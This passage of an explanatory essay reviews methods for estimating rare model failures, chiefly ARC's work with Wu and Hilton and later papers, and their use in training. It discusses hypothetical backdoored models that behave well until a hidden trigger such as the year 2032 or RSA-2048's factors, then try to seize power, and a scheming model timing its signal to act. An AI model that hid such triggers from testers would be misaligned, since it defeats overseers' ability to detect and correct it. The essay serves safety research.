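A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too high scores about 1.4, and one ten times too low scores about 6.7. The score grows without limit as the estimate approaches 0.

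Two of the methods use *importance sampling*, which means drawing inputs from a different distribution that makes the event more common, then correcting for the change. Suppose a model misbehaves when three particular words appear in three particular places, and each word normally appears in its place once in 1,000 inputs. The true probability is one in a billion. A tester who inserts each word half the time will see the event in one run out of eight. Each word now appears 500 times as often as normal, so each event is weighted by 1/500³, or 8 × 10⁻⁹. One eighth of this is 10⁻⁹, which matches the true probability. The hard part is knowing which words to insert. Wu and Hilton used gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the model's preference for the target token.

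Their other two methods fit a probability distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolate to rare cases. The better one, *quadratic logit decomposition*, splits the last layer's activity into a part along a direction that leads to the target token and a remainder. It treats the two as independent and pairs each run's first part with every run's remainder, so the 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion artificial cases. A sorting trick makes it unnecessary to check them one by one.

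Importance sampling did best, and quadratic logit decomposition came second, ahead of plain sampling. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this work, Hilton (2025) said that accuracy varied a great deal between kinds of input and that black-box methods were currently ahead. He counted importance sampling as black-box, although it uses gradients. He hoped that later methods would make much more use of the layers before the last one. ARC has since returned to simpler networks with random weights.

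Matolcsi calls this a negative result for ARC's approach, and the measurements support him. But these experiments could not reveal that importance sampling will probably report 0 if a trigger is too hard to find, because it needs actual inputs that cause the event. A backdoor that checks a digital signature has triggers this hard to find. Extrapolating from internal activity does not require finding such an input, which is why Wu and Hilton remained interested in it.

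### Later methods

Wu and Hilton's score cannot handle estimates of 0, so they adjusted each method's outputs using a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object to this adjustment, since someone who needed the estimates in practice would not know the true probabilities. They propose a score that stays finite at 0 and lets the user choose how much worse it is to underestimate a danger than to overestimate it.

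They also point out that quadratic logit decomposition assumes its two parts are independent, but only makes them uncorrelated. Uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, especially when extreme values are common, as they are in language models. In their tests, the method tended to overestimate the probability of rare events.

Parulekar and Liu's alternative breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. In a simplified example, the method starts with a thousand samples of the model's internal activity and keeps the hundred that come closest to producing the target token. It copies these until there are a thousand again, moves each copy slightly at random, and repeats. If it reaches the target after nine rounds, keeping a tenth of the samples each time, the estimated probability is (1/10)⁹, or one in a billion. The random moves must keep the samples typical of the model's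 activity, so they guide the moves with a distribution fitted to real samples.

When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, the new method beat quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. The older method could still do better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily, because it leaned towards higher estimates. The new method's accuracy depends on its fitted distribution. If a backdoor responds to a pattern of activity unlike anything in the samples, that distribution may not give the pattern a sensible probability.

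Two papers from 2026 deal with larger models and less extreme events. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a model whose answers vary at random gives a harmful answer to a fixed request. The method adjusts the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, samples answers from that version, and corrects for the change. It can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answer.

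*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) covers variation in the prompts. It applies a method called RARETRAP to ten models with public weights and to commercial models that outsiders can only query. The method's estimates agreed closely with direct sampling wherever both were available. The paper makes no specific claim about accuracy for events much rarer than those direct sampling could check.

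These methods help find failures that ordinary testing would miss. However, none of the experiments included a deliberately hidden trigger. The rarest events that anyone could check had a probability of about one in a billion, which is about 10²¹ times the probability of one input in 2¹⁰⁰.

In *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi says ARC's method would eventually have to handle questions such as how likely ChatGPT is, when given ten random words from a dictionary, to reply with at least a hundred words and end with a threat to kill the user. A story could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that he thinks no method could reliably add up their probabilities. If the model can search the web, the answer also depends on what it finds there.

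### Training against an estimated probability

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to use the estimates mainly to train models. In its scheme, one process adjusts the input distribution to raise the estimated probability of a catastrophe, while another adjusts the model to lower it. Ordinary adversarial training is similar but has to find individual inputs that make the model fail. ARC's scheme would only need to find a distribution on which failures are common enough for the estimator to detect.

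Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers could show it fake news articles from 2032, but a mistake, such as the wrong president, might reveal that they are fake. Testers could instead randomise the president's name and every other detail they are unsure of. Some of the resulting articles might be convincing, even if nobody knows which. The estimator might identify three neurons that each check one detail, and determine that the model would misbehave if all three were active at once. Developers could then select against models with this mechanism without ever producing an article that triggers it.

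A better distribution therefore reduces the problem of the lazy estimator but doesn't remove it. If the testers raise the probability of a trigger from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to one in a billion, a million samples will still almost certainly miss it, but the task becomes much more realistic for an estimator that uses the network's structure.

Matolcsi expects even this to be very hard. Someone has to describe a distribution in which every input looks realistic and on which the model might misbehave, without being able to point to a single such input. The estimates must also be very reliable, or training may produce a model that exploits their errors.

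He also discusses an old example of Christiano's that was designed to defeat such a search. RSA-2048 is a published 2,048-bit number that cryptographers built from two large primes to be extremely hard to factor. A model could behave well until it sees the two factors and then try to seize power. It can check the factors by multiplying them, so false ones wouldn't trigger it. A random 1,024-bit number has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰⁸ of being one of the factors. Suppose the model also has an ordinary fault that causes a catastrophe once in a billion inputs, and the estimator is wrong about that rate by 1%. That error is about 10²⁹⁷ times larger than the trigger's contribution, so training to lower the total would have no noticeable effect on the trigger. An ARC researcher who responded to Matolcsi in 2025 named estimates "lost in the noise" as one of the objections that worried them most.

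One answer from ARC is to describe the distribution indirectly. "Inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048" is a well-defined distribution even if nobody can produce a sample from it. The model would misbehave on nearly all of those inputs, so the estimator would not have to detect a tiny probability. Hilton suggests the same for inputs that a cryptographic hash function turns into a long string of zeros. A sampler could not use such a description, but a mechanistic estimator might, by finding the part of the network that multiplies two numbers and compares the result with RSA-2048, and then working out what happens if they match. The search would still have to find this description among all the possible ones. That would be easier if π had recorded the multiplication check when training created it, but ARC has not demonstrated either step. Matolcsi knew of no worked-out proposal when he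 wrote.

ARC's other answer is that its estimates need only be as good as the information represented in the model's weights, even if that leaves them inaccurate in absolute terms. Suppose a model misbehaves on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in two of every 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, all three will occur together in about eight prompts in a trillion. If they always occur together, the true rate is 25 million times higher. Any such correlation is a fact about the people who write prompts. ARC holds that the explanation should include the correlation if the model's weights represent it, and can otherwise leave it out.

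Matolcsi finds this reasonable, but he thinks it gives up on predicting ordinary misbehaviour, since a model probably contains no information about how often users will happen to trigger it. He also spent a year at ARC without working out what "knows" means here. It could refer to probabilities that training has built into the weights without the model ever calculating them, but he could not make this idea precise. It could also refer to a probability that a scheming model calculates while it plans, such as the chance that its signal to act will ever arrive. That number would be somewhere in the model's activity during a single run, but to read it, developers would need a way to extract what the model knows, which is the problem ARC's work on explanations was meant to solve.
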